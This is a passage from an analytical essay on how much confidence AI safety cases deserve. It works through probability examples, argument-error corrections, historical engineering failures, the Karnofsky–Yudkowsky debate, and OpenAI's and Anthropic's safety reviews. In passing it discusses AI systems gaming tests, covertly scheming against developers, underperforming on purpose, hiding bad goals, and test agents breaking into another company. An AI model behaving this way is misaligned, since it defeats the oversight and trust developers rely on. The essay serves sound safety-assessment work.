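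A false premise also does not always lead to catastrophe, since the specification might be slightly wrong in a way that does little harm. If the developer is 99 percent confident in each of five independent premises, the chance that at least one is false is 4.9 percent. The developer could still claim a 2 percent risk if such errors end in catastrophe no more than about two times in five, but would need separate evidence for that fraction. The calculation also depends on the five premises together establishing the top claim, and it leaves out the chance that the whole argument is mistaken.

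### Separate lines of argument

Every premise added to an argument lowers confidence in its conclusion, but a second argument for the same claim can raise confidence, because the claim is true if either argument is sound. If two arguments each have a 10 percent chance of being unsound, and the chances are independent, the chance that both are unsound is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent.

Two arguments about the same system usually have something in common, though. Suppose both assume that the specification is right, and there is a 3 percent chance that it is not. If the specification is right, each argument is sound with probability 0.9/0.97, or about 92.8 percent, and unsound with probability 7.2 percent. The total doubt is therefore

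0.03 + 0.97 × 0.072² ≈ 0.035, or 3.5 percent.

A third argument of the same kind lowers this only to 3.04 percent, and no number of further arguments can bring it below 3 percent. With two arguments, the developer can get the total down to 2 percent only if the doubt about the shared assumption is below about 1.2 percent. If behavioural tests and interpretability research both check the system against the same written specification, neither reduces the doubt about whether that specification is right, even though they look like very different kinds of evidence.

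Bev Littlewood and David Wright studied this problem for safety software in *The Use of Multilegged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims for Software-Based Systems* (2007). They built a probability model of a simplified safety system with two arguments for its safety, one based on statistical testing and the other on formal verification, which checks a program mathematically against its specification. In an example they considered reasonably plausible, adding the second argument cut the doubt left by the first to a third. That would reduce a 10 percent doubt to 3.3 percent, a much smaller reduction than if the two arguments were independent.

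They also found that a second argument can lower confidence in the claim even when all its evidence is favourable. Something similar could happen to an AI developer. Suppose the developer is 98 percent confident, and the remaining 2 percent is the chance that the system is unsafe and games its tests. A new audit then finds nothing wrong at all. Auditors usually find some harmless oddity even in a safe system, so a safe system gets a perfect result only 30 percent of the time, while one that games tests gets it 90 percent of the time. The developer's confidence after the perfect result should be

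(0.98 × 0.3) / (0.98 × 0.3 + 0.02 × 0.9) = 94.2 percent.

The example shows only that a developer has to ask how a safe system would have scored before treating a perfect score as evidence of safety. Littlewood and Wright do not claim that such reversals happen when real experts judge real systems.

The two arguments with the least in common are probably that the system's goals are safe and that it could not cause a catastrophe whatever its goals were. If the arguments are independent and there is about a 14 percent chance that each is wrong, the chance that both are wrong is about 2 percent. A developer could therefore be 98 percent confident in safety while the system works under restrictions. The second argument depends on those restrictions, so it no longer applies after launch, and the developer's confidence falls to about 86 percent.

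### Disputes over attaching numbers

Bloomfield and Rushby do not think a single number can express how much confidence a safety case deserves. They ask whether the argument is logically sound, how thoroughly its authors looked for defeaters, and which doubts remain. Assessors can still carry probabilities upwards from the evidence to the top claim, much as in the calculations above. But they also measure how strongly each piece of evidence supports its claim, separately from how probable the claim is given that evidence.

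This second measure matters when a developer starts out confident. In the earlier example, where 90 percent of unsafe systems pass the tests, a safe system is only 1.1 times as likely to pass as an unsafe one. An assessor who requires a minimum weight of evidence would reject those tests, however confident the developer ended up.

Assurance 2.0 gives reviewers an organised list of doubts to examine, but it cannot supply the probabilities. Bloomfield and Rushby also want the justification to be "indefeasible", meaning that no credible new information would overturn it. AI developers are unlikely to meet that standard soon, because nobody designed the AI's goal system, researchers only partly understand it, and new information about it arrives all the time.

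In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), Stephen Barrett, Philip Fox and colleagues tried the method on a safety case arguing that an AI model lacks the ability to help with cyberattacks. They found it difficult to put numbers on their confidence, but trying to do so could improve the case. To make the estimates easier to repeat, they used language models instead of experts in a Delphi exercise, in which participants give estimates, read one another's reasons and revise. They also proposed a way to decide which defeaters to investigate first.

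A repeatable estimate can still be wrong. Language models trained on similar data may share a blind spot, in which case their agreement would mean little. It is also harder to argue that a system has safe goals than that it lacks a dangerous ability. If skilled testers try hard to get a model to hack something and fail, they have fairly direct evidence that it can't, unless it is underperforming on purpose. No comparable experiment shows that a system will not misuse power it has never had.

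Feakins and colleagues raise a more basic objection: most AI safety cases start too late. Developers justify releasing a finished system by pointing to tests that found nothing wrong with it. Engineers trust a jet engine because of the decisions they made at every stage of its design, and the tests are one step among many. Feakins and colleagues would start the safety case before training, with a list of hazards. The developer would remove or reduce each hazard, record the risk that remains, name someone responsible for accepting it, and keep the safety case up to date until the system is retired.

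Their own example starts from the goal that a system "does not lead to catastrophic impact" and covers two dangers, a system that hides bad goals behind good behaviour and one that helps people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each, it links evidence to controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. A developer who worked this way would leave a record that outsiders could check, and would partly answer the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Engineers call the result he fears "paper safety", meaning a document written to approve a decision that someone has already made.

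The critique is less helpful for choosing between 95 and 99 percent. Feakins and colleagues expect many numerical methods from older industries to work poorly on AI. They also write that even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe would seem to have infinite severity, and turn to the rule that a risk must be as low as reasonably practicable. But if the severity were infinite, a risk of one in a billion would be as unacceptable as 2 percent. Their comparison with engines is also weaker than it looks, because engineers don't choose an AI's goals part by part, so a careful record of the training is weaker evidence about the AI it produced.

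The numbers that do exist are easy to misuse in a safety case. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, as an example of reducing a risk and accepting what remains. The two organisations report cutting scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developer, from over 10 percent to under 1 percent. Those percentages measure how often models acted covertly in tests, so a developer would be wrong to enter "under 1 percent" as the probability that a system has unsafe goals.

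### What OpenAI publishes

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally, these documents would be safety cases, which OpenAI calls "an aspirational north star". It acknowledges that safety cases for AI are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings unplanned behaviour.

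OpenAI's guidelines cover how a company trains a model to behave well, contains it and monitors it. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that they include tamper-proof records of what AI agents do and limits on evaluation awareness that, if exceeded, would block further training. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that several senior managers would review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the training run. The managers in charge of training would answer for the case in their performance reviews.

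These guidelines cover only training, not the use of models inside or outside the company, so they do not apply when a developer gives a trained system broad authority. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi thinks full compliance would greatly improve on current practice but would still not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He worries in particular about relying on lists of known risks. He would also count an attempted violation as an incident even when a safeguard stops it, which makes sense for a system that will later work without that safeguard.

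By November, safety cases had become part of the company's process, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A safety review must approve a model's move from research to employee use, and then to wider release. During training, when the company is less sure of a model's alignment, it relies more on isolation and monitoring. As the model gains access to more of the world, alignment and controls on the wider system become more important. In the earlier calculation, this means that as a model gains freedom, the safety case depends less on the argument about restrictions and more on the argument about goals, so the doubt about its goals has to shrink.

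Apollo Research agreed in November to examine part of OpenAI's evidence. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims that its team of six will assess over four months:

- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests and simulated attacks do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

These claims depend heavily on each other. If a model can plan subversion without leaving detectable reasoning, a clean record in tests and internal use is much weaker evidence, so one false claim undermines two others. Apollo may publish unfavourable findings, but it needs OpenAI's formal confirmation, or independent proof, to publish anything it learned from talking to employees.

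### What Anthropic publishes

The argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) looks much more like a traditional safety case. The misalignment part rests on eight claims. Some are about the models, such as that they are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Others are about safeguards, and one is that the company has considered enough ways for things to go wrong. The report also lists limitations, including that capabilities might change suddenly with scale.

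The central claim is that severe misalignment which nobody has noticed, and which affects a model's behaviour everywhere, is "very unlikely". Four lines of argument support it, and each reaches a weaker conclusion on its own:

| Line of argument | Such misalignment is |
|---|---|
| Experience with earlier Anthropic models | Unlikely |
| Experience with training designed to produce bad behaviour | Somewhat unlikely |
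| The particular training these models received | Somewhat unlikely |
| The alignment assessment of these models | Unlikely |

Whether four such arguments together justify "very unlikely" depends on whether they share assumptions. Suppose the two rated "unlikely" leave 10 percent doubt each and the two rated "somewhat unlikely" leave 30 percent each. If the four are independent, the chance that all of them fail is 0.09 percent. If each argument's doubt includes a 3 percent chance that one shared assumption is false, the chance rises to 3.04 percent, more than 30 times as high. The arguments may share the assumption that Anthropic would have noticed if a model had hidden its goals, since both its experience with earlier models and its assessment of the present ones seem to depend on it.

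Several of the remaining claims concern what would happen if the models were misaligned. Anthropic considers it "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe even then. If "somewhat likely" means 60 percent and the chance of hidden misalignment is 2 percent, the combined risk is 40 percent of 2 percent, or 0.8 percent. Most of those safeguards no longer apply after a launch, so the risk returns to about 2 percent. Anthropic wrote the argument for models that people can still supervise, and a developer would have to replace the part about safeguards before reusing it for a launch.

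In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. They call their review relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They could therefore check whether the conclusions follow from the evidence described, but not whether the description is accurate. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but METR states that the company made no redactions and that the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

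Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) explains that the company updates its argument in risk reports every three to six months. It also separately describes recent misbehaviour, such as a model submitting a sensitive form on a real website. This partly provides the continuous record that Feakins and colleagues want. The approach works only as long as a mistake in one report can be corrected in the next.

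### Words instead of probabilities

Anthropic states its eight claims, their sub-claims and its overall ratings in words, without figures. In February 2026 the company judged the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible", according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*. The rating for misalignment had risen to "low" by the August report, according to the Japanese outlet ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*. OpenAI's statement of its new requirement doesn't set a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe, and neither do the guidelines that thezvi and The Indian Express list.

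Describing risk in words avoids suggesting a precision that nobody has, as a figure such as 0.4 percent would, but a word can't be compared with a risk ceiling. Suppose background risk is 0.1 percent a year and safety work cuts launch risk by 10 percent a year, which puts the ceiling at 1 percent. A "low" launch risk is below that ceiling if "low" means 0.1 percent, but if it means 2 percent, the developer should wait seven years.

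*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends that a hypothetical government AI project stop at formal checkpoints until it has a safety case for continuing. At each checkpoint, a team separate from the people who manage the risks would estimate the probability of catastrophe. This team would have less reason than the risk managers to want a low estimate.

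## Allowing for an error in the argument itself

A safety case can list doubts about its premises, but it cannot fully allow for the chance that the whole argument is wrong. An *argument error* is a mistake in the reasoning, model or definitions behind a safety estimate, and the estimate does not include the chance of such a mistake. If a developer calculates a risk of one in a million, an argument error is probably thousands of times more likely than that, so most of the real risk may come from the chance that the argument is wrong.

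Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that experts who calculate the probability of a disaster are really giving its probability *if their argument is sound*. The overall probability is

If the argument itself may contain an error, the overall probability of an outcome is (probability if the argument is sound × chance that it is sound) + (probability if the argument is flawed × chance that it is flawed).

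Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks very solid, so a reader gives it only a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw, and thinks that even with such a flaw the chance of catastrophe would be only 1 in 1,000. The chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is then one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. So if the catastrophe did happen, the argument was probably flawed.

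Now suppose an AI developer has an argument that the risk of catastrophic failure is one in a million. There is a 2 percent chance that the argument is flawed and a 10 percent chance of disaster if it is. The total is

0.98 × 0.000001 + 0.02 × 0.10 ≈ 0.002, or 0.2 percent.

That is 16.4 million expected deaths, compared with 8,200 at one in a million. Lowering the argument's estimate to one in a billion would barely change the total, because nearly all of the 0.2 percent comes from the second part.

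The table shows the overall risk for other values, always starting from an argument for one in a million.

| Chance of a flaw | Disaster in 1 in 1,000 cases if flawed | In 10% | In 50% | In 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.0002% | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.09% |
| 2% | 0.002% | 0.2% | 1% | 1.8% |
| 10% | 0.01% | 1% | 5% | 9% |

The correction is smaller for the developer who is 98 percent confident. The remaining 2 percent should already include the chance of an error in the argument, but the developer might have copied that figure from the conclusion of its safety case. If there is a 5 percent chance that the case is flawed, and a 30 percent chance of disaster if it is, the risk is 0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.30, or 3.4 percent, so the developer should be 96.6 percent confident.

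Ord and colleagues acknowledge that a flaw in an argument can mean the true risk is lower than estimated, but when the estimate is near zero, there is almost no room for the truth to be lower. When the estimate is very high, allowing for a flaw lowers it. If an argument puts the risk of a launch ending in catastrophe at 99 percent, but there is a 20 percent chance that the argument is flawed and the risk would then be 10 percent, the overall risk is about 81 percent.

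### How often experts' arguments are wrong

Ord and colleagues divide an argument into theory, model and calculations. The chance that the argument is sound is the product of three probabilities: that the theory is good enough for the purpose, that the model is good enough given that theory, and that the calculations are correct.

Lord Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Earth was wrong because the theory behind it was flawed. He calculated an age of 20 to 40 million years from the planet's temperature and the rate at which heat passes through rock. Nobody yet knew about radioactive decay, which heats the Earth from inside. The Earth is more than 100 times as old as he estimated.

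The American nuclear test Castle Bravo, on 1 March 1954, shows how a model can fail even when the theory behind it is well understood. The designers at Los Alamos predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons, but it reached 15. Their model left out the reactions of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died. The designers were leading physicists who knew how much was at stake, so the error is hard to dismiss as carelessness.

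Calculations fail for more ordinary reasons. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. A widely used Java search program had a bug that went unnoticed for nine years because it caused errors only in very large lists. An AI developer has reason to worry about faults like this, which stay hidden until conditions become extreme.

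Nobody has good statistics on mistakes in risk assessments, so Ord and colleagues use error rates from other kinds of work.

| Work | Share with an error |
|---|---|
| Biomedical papers that journals retracted | 0.006% |
| The same, if all journals received as much scrutiny as the top ones | 0.1–1% |
| Drug doses in hospitals | 1–2% |
| Statistical results in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* | About 11% |
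| Spreadsheets in everyday use | About 88% |

The rates vary so much partly because they measure different things. Many errors in spreadsheets and statistics are harmless, while journals usually retract a paper only for a serious fault that other researchers have noticed. Some retractions are for misconduct, but most are for honest mistakes. Ord and colleagues conclude that the chance of a serious flaw in a scientific argument is probably above 1 in 1,000, and that a similar rate is reasonable for each simple calculation.

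If one step in 1,000 contains an error, a 20-step argument has a 2 percent chance of containing at least one, which is the figure used in the AI example. That figure covers only calculation errors, and the theory of how training shapes an AI's goals is far less developed than nuclear physics was in 1954. If the developer gives its theory a 90 percent chance of being good enough, its model a 95 percent chance and its calculations a 99.9 percent chance, the chance of a flaw is about 15 percent. With a 10 percent chance of disaster after a flaw, the total risk is about 1.5 percent, even if the risk calculated in the argument is far smaller.

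Regulators in older industries already have trouble with such claims. Lorenzo Strigini, whose work on software testing set limits on what a clean record can prove, addressed the problem at a workshop in June 2025. *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini, 2025) describes intensive, expensive analyses that conclude accidents are improbable enough to authorise operation, and that are "so often wrong".

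### The Large Hadron Collider

Ord and colleagues tested their method on the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the particle accelerator at CERN near Geneva. Critics feared that its collisions might create tiny black holes that would swallow the Earth. Shortly before the collider started, the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano published a safety analysis with three lines of defence:

- Several different physical theories imply that such black holes would decay almost at once.
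- If they did not decay, they would probably keep an electric charge. Cosmic rays would then have made charged black holes that stopped inside the Earth long ago, and the Earth is still here.
- If they were both stable and neutral, either they would need longer to consume the Earth than it will naturally last, or similar black holes would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

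Each line of defence matters only if the ones before it fail, so the whole argument is much stronger than any single line. Ord and colleagues praised this structure but still did not think the report should be the final word.

Their reasoning starts from the number of expected deaths that people would accept. If the limit is 1,000 and 6.5 billion people are alive, then

chance of a flaw × chance of disaster if flawed < 1,000 / 6.5 billion, or about 1.5 in 10 million.

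Ord and colleagues generously assume that only one in 10,000 arguments as good as this one has a serious flaw. The chance of disaster if the argument is flawed would then have to be below 0.15 percent, which they think is too bold to assume without a separate argument. The earlier collider at Brookhaven had run for five years on a safety argument with a gap that its experts had missed.

Making the original estimate smaller does not help if the argument behind it may be flawed. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), physicists never published odds of a black hole disaster at the LHC, but Mangano spoke at an Oxford conference of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Suppose there is one chance in 10,000 that the argument is flawed and, if it is, one chance in a million of disaster. The overall risk is then 10⁻¹⁰, or 10³⁰ times Mangano's figure. The physicist Lisa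 Randall made the same point in another context when she wrote that a prediction of low risk is meaningless if the uncertainty in its assumptions is much greater than the predicted risk.

The LHC has since run for years without disaster. This is only weak evidence that the critics of the safety report were wrong, because the Earth would very probably have survived even if the risk had been 1 in 1,000.

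### A bound that assumes the worst

The formula requires the probability of disaster if the argument is flawed, which is often unknown. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) avoids estimating it by assuming the worst case, a probability of 1.

Bishop and colleagues examined a way of reasoning used in the early 1990s during the licensing of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor. Its software had to shut the reactor down in an emergency. Some experts seemed to argue that because they were reasonably confident the software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, they could claim a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 and treat that as certain. Bishop and colleagues asked whether this tenfold margin justified ignoring the remaining doubt.

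Suppose an expert has confidence 1 − *x* that a system's failure probability is at most *y*, and tells us nothing else. The most pessimistic belief that fits this statement puts the failure probability at exactly *y* if the expert is right and at 1, certain failure, if the expert is wrong. The overall probability of failure is then

(1 − *x*) × *y* + *x* × 1 = *x* + *y* − *xy*.

If an expert is 99 percent confident that the risk is at most 1 in 10,000, the bound is about 1 percent, the worst case calculated earlier. Lowering *y* from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million would still leave a bound of about 1 percent. The doubt *x* has to be smaller than the risk the expert finally claims, so an expert who wants to claim a risk of at most 1 in 1,000 must be 99.91 percent confident that it is at most 1 in 10,000.

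The bound comes from Ord and colleagues' formula when the chance of disaster after a flaw is set at 100 percent. For the AI developer whose argument has a 2 percent chance of a flaw, it gives a total risk of 2 percent, ten times the 0.2 percent in the earlier example. The two figures differ only because they assume different chances of disaster if the argument is flawed.

Bishop and colleagues call the result disappointing and too conservative to be practical on its own, but a record of successful operation quickly improves it. Suppose the expert is 99 percent confident that the failure probability is at most 0.05 percent.

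| Demands without a failure | Highest failure probability consistent with the expert's belief |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.05% |
| 10 | 0.085% |
| 50 | 0.057% |
| 1,000 | 0.0504% |

Ten successes help so much because a system certain to fail would have failed on the first demand. The table assumes that the demands are like those in real use and that the testers notice every failure. A developer cannot collect such a record for a launch, because the first real demand may end in catastrophe. The developer therefore remains in the first row of the table.

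At Sizewell B, experts could not agree that the evidence supported a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure, so the regulators accepted 1 in 1,000, which later testing supported. They accepted the weaker figure partly because a simpler hardware system could also shut the reactor down, and a launched AI system has no such backup.

If the same argument covers 100 launches, an error in it would affect all of them, so the 1 percent doubt counts only once and the total risk is at most about 2 percent. Treating the doubt as a separate 1 percent risk at every launch would give a total of 64 percent. Bishop and colleagues warn against repeating the bound in this way, because the most cautious assumption about one demand on a system is not the most cautious about many.

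### Karnofsky's scenario

Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) estimated a much higher chance of error in the argument. He asked readers to suppose that the institute has built an intelligence vastly superior to humans and developed a formal argument that its goals are "Friendly", meaning reasonably in harmony with what humans want. The institute believes the argument is airtight, and 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people have checked it. The institute then switches the system on and lets it reshape the world as it sees fit.

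Karnofsky put the probability of a bad outcome above 90 percent. By this he meant an outcome essentially as bad as an AI with unfriendly goals would bring about. He said that he had no tight argument for the figure, but his reasoning has four premises:

- The system is so powerful that nobody can stop it.
- A small error is enough for catastrophe. He took this premise from the institute's own arguments.
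- The error could be in many places. The formal goals might not match what the programmers had in mind, or might match it and still be catastrophic in a way nobody expected. The goals might also be right while the system's picture of the world is wrong, which might become visible only after it had changed a great deal.
- Complex plans usually fail when people cannot try them out and learn from the results.

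The conclusion depends mostly on the last premise. If each of the 100 checkers independently had a 5 percent chance of noticing a given flaw, all of them would miss it only 0.6 percent of the time. For the risk to stay above 90 percent, the fatal flaws must be ones that hardly anyone could find by thinking. Karnofsky believed that only experiments would reveal them, and he described the plan as the world's largest bet on a complex, untested theory.

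His figure also requires a high rate of error in each part of the argument. Suppose the argument can fail in four independent ways, through the three errors he named or through something he had not thought of, and that any one failure is fatal. For the risk to reach 90 percent, each part must have a 44 percent chance of being wrong. For 98 percent confidence, each part can have at most a 0.5 percent chance of being wrong. Karnofsky's premises make 98 percent confidence look doubtful, but they do not by themselves show that the error rates are as high as 44 percent.

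#### Security proofs that failed

Karnofsky illustrated his concern with a comment by Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography. Wei Dai feared that a proof of an AI design's safety, or the formal definition of safety it used, would turn out to be wrong. He wrote that such errors were common in cryptographic security proofs, even after decades of research into how to write them. He expected a proof of friendliness to be much harder to get right, and he did not expect there to be decades to refine the methods. Karnofsky thought the comparison understated the risk.

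A security proof shows that if an attacker can break a system, then some stated assumption must be false, such as the assumption that very large numbers are hard to factor. *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2019) describes four ways such a proof can fail to guarantee security. The description of the system may leave out a necessary check, the definition of an attack may be too narrow, an assumption may be false, or the proof itself may contain a mistake.

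Bluetooth, the standard for short-range wireless connections, is an example. When two devices connect, each sends the other the two coordinates of a point on a mathematical curve, and they use these points to create a secret key. Each device then displays a six-digit number, and the owner confirms that the numbers match. In 2009, Yehuda Lindell published what he called a "rigorous proof of security" for this method. His proof assumed that the six-digit number depended on both coordinates, but real devices calculated it from only the first.

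Nine years later, Eli Biham and Lior Neumann found an attack that worked on all Bluetooth implementations. An attacker between the two devices could replace the second coordinate with zero, and the displayed numbers would still match. A quarter of the time, both devices ended up with a key that the attacker knew. Lindell had proved that a slightly different system was secure, and nobody noticed the difference while companies sold billions of devices.

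The proof's own logic can also be wrong. The journal page for *Critical perspectives on provable security* lists major proofs with fallacies, beginning with one for a method of preparing messages for encryption. Another paper broke three schemes for secure record-keeping, all of which came with security proofs. In a mailing list discussion of that paper soon afterward, *Security proofs prove non-failproof*, Metzger (2017) called himself a big fan of proofs but noted that people can always prove the wrong thing.

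These cases support Wei Dai's claim that intelligent people can accept a flawed proof for years. They cannot be used to estimate how often proofs fail, because a list of failures leaves out the proofs that have held up. They also do not show that a flaw in an AI safety proof would usually be fatal. Cryptographers have to defend against opponents who look for every gap, whereas a system with good goals would have no reason to exploit a gap in the proof about it. But a system with bad goals might be a more capable opponent than any human attacker.

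Proofs have some value even when they cannot guarantee safety. Koblitz and Menezes say that proofs force designers to be precise and rule out certain kinds of attack, so testers can concentrate on the others. In the formula, a proof lowers the chance of a flaw, but not to zero.

#### The replies

Yudkowsky, who worked at the institute, answered that Karnofsky might have misunderstood what the proof was for. The institute wanted to prove that a system would keep its goals when it rewrote itself, because Yudkowsky considered disaster certain without that. It did not expect the proof to guarantee safety, most of which would come from choosing the right thing to prove. If Karnofsky was picturing a team that relied on proof alone, Yudkowsky thought 90 percent was too low.

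Yudkowsky asked, however, how Karnofsky could be so sure of failure if he had allowed for a serious effort to choose the right goals and build in ways to detect errors. Yudkowsky argued that the human mind is complicated but finite, so there are only so many mistakes to find, and he asked what Karnofsky knew in advance that 100 outstanding people would all miss. He added that he would be fairly relaxed if humanity had 200 years to work on the problem and no penalty for a wrong guess.

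This objection rightly questions the precision of "over 90 percent", but it does not show that the risk is low. A finite problem can still be too large to solve in the time available. One commenter pointed out that attackers had recently combined 14 separate bugs to break into the Chrome web browser, which is also finite. Yudkowsky's relaxed case also leaves out what worried Karnofsky most, which is that a wrong guess at launch carries the greatest possible penalty.

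Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, was more conciliatory. After reading a draft, he said he generally agreed that Karnofsky's complaints were either correct or, if incorrect, ones the institute had not yet answered clearly in writing. In the discussion under Muehlhauser (2012), *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute*, he argued that governments would find AI research much harder to ban than nuclear weapons, because it needs only computers and nobody can easily tell which programs are dangerous. Other defenders added that a careful team might fail but careless teams almost certainly would.

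If somebody is certain to launch, it is better for the careful team to do so at a 90 percent risk than for another team to do so at 99 percent. The careful team's launch would still carry a 90 percent risk, and of the risk ceilings calculated earlier, only those as extreme as Bostrom's 97 percent for launching now or never would allow that.

Karnofsky replied in the same discussion that he thought the institute's approach was more dangerous than traditional software development. Programmers normally build something, try it, and correct it, whereas the institute wanted to prove a system safe before running it. In a separate exchange with Yudkowsky, he accepted that a very general AI might need a substantially different approach, but he did not see why that had to mean proof of safety before any trial.

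AI companies have since taken an approach closer to the one Karnofsky preferred. They test their models heavily and have no formal proof that their goals are safe. His figure of over 90 percent therefore does not apply directly to a developer today. His premise about experiments still applies to whatever the developer cannot test before launch, such as how the system behaves once nobody can stop it.

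### Would this reasoning forbid everything?

Nobody can prove beyond all doubt that an ordinary act will not destroy the world. If even a tiny chance that an argument contains an error matters when the stakes are high enough, it might seem that people should never do anything.

Ord and colleagues reply with the example of dropping a pencil. Nobody knows of any plausible way this could destroy the world, so it seems just as likely that *not* dropping the pencil would do so, and the two possibilities cancel out. The risks of launching and not launching a powerful AI do not cancel out in this way, because people can describe in some detail how a launch could lead to catastrophe. Waiting has dangers too, but they are mostly different ones, such as war or a reckless rival, and the developer can estimate them separately.

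The developer must apply the same formula to its estimates of the risk of waiting, because an argument that waiting is safe can also contain a mistake. Suppose the developer argues that a year's delay carries a 0.1 percent risk of extinction, but there is a 10 percent chance that the argument is flawed, in which case the risk is 2 percent. The overall risk of waiting is then 0.29 percent. Because the formula changes the estimated risks of both launching and waiting, it does not favour delay in principle.

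Price considers a related objection, "Pascal's mugging", in which someone demands that we act on a tiny probability merely because the claimed stakes are enormous. He replies that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. He answers the objection that these figures are subjective by arguing that risk managers often have to work with imprecise and contested judgements, because doing nothing is also a choice.

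Ord and colleagues acknowledge that their own argument could be flawed. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that they are wrong and people should believe a report's figure of one in a billion, and a 10 percent chance that the right figure is one in a million. The weighted average is about one in 10 million, which is 100 times the report's figure.

### If the argument fails

If the safety argument for a collider failed, there would still be many reasons to expect survival. A disaster would require the collider to produce black holes that are stable and grow quickly, and a mistake in one calculation does not make all of this true. This is a reasonable case for putting the chance of disaster far below the 0.15 percent that Ord and colleagues required, although they were right to ask for the case in writing.

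With a powerful AI, the fallback is much weaker. If the argument for its goals fails, the developer has launched a system with goals that nobody has good reason to trust. Yudkowsky thinks that an AI pursuing the vast majority of goals that look good at first glance would kill everyone, so he would put the chance of disaster after a serious flaw close to 100 percent. Someone who doubts that AI systems pursue goals in any strong sense, or who expects most errors in training to be minor, could put it below 10 percent. Christiano's estimate of the chance of a takeover, roughly 50 percent, lies between the two.

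The developer can work backward from its risk ceiling to find how reliable its argument has to be. If a sound argument would leave almost no risk, the highest acceptable chance that the argument is flawed is the risk ceiling divided by the chance of disaster if it is flawed.

| Chance of disaster if the argument is flawed | Ceiling of 2% | Ceiling of 1% | Ceiling of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
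| 10% | 20% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 4% | 2% | 0.02% |
| 90% | 2.2% | 1.1% | 0.01% |

Careful people might reach the figures in the first two columns, at least where they think a flaw would usually be harmless. The last column gives the limit for each launch if 100 launches have a combined risk of 1 percent. Meeting that limit requires an argument with at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw, and in the lower rows the argument must be more reliable than Ord and colleagues estimate published science to be.

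Ord and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the chance of a flaw. Other people can repeat the calculations independently. One team can try to assess the risk objectively while another tries to show that the danger is real, with each criticising the other's work. Analysts can also check whether their model correctly predicts smaller and more common accidents. Ord and colleagues think such methods could often reduce the chance of error by several orders of magnitude.

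Checking predictions against smaller accidents is the most promising of these for AI, because smaller failures do happen. Suppose a developer's safety argument in June 2026 had implied a one in a million chance that agents under test would break into another company that summer, while the chance would have been 5 percent if the argument was flawed. Before the break-in at Hugging Face, the developer gave a 2 percent chance to a flaw. Afterwards, that chance should have risen to

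(0.02 × 0.05) / (0.02 × 0.05 + 0.98 × 0.000001) = 99.9 percent.

To learn this much from an accident, the developer has to write down in advance how likely smaller failures would be if its safety argument were correct. Otherwise it can revise the argument to fit each incident and remain just as confident in the launch.

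## Getting probabilities from experts and forecasters

Several inputs to these calculations can't be based on records of similar events. For example, no one has data on how often powerful AI systems launched on flawed safety arguments cause disasters, so that probability has to come from someone's judgement. Researchers have methods for collecting, checking and combining such judgements, and the choice of method can decide whether a developer launches.

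### Asking the question

In structured elicitation, an organiser takes a group of experts through fixed steps:

1. The organiser writes a question that everyone will read in the same way.
2. Each expert answers it privately and writes down reasons.
3. The experts read one another's reasons, preferably without names attached.
4. Each expert privately revises the first answer, or keeps it.
5. The organiser combines the final answers, giving more weight to experts who did well on test questions with known answers.

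Reports of an expert's estimate can change the period it covers. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent was for "the next decade". A summary in the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) changed this to "this decade". The data journalist Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, changed it to "by 2030", which is less than half the time Hubinger meant.

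Even carefully worded questions can produce puzzling forecasts. The research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. They gave this a 50% chance of happening by 2042. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. The Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts does not know why the gap is so large.

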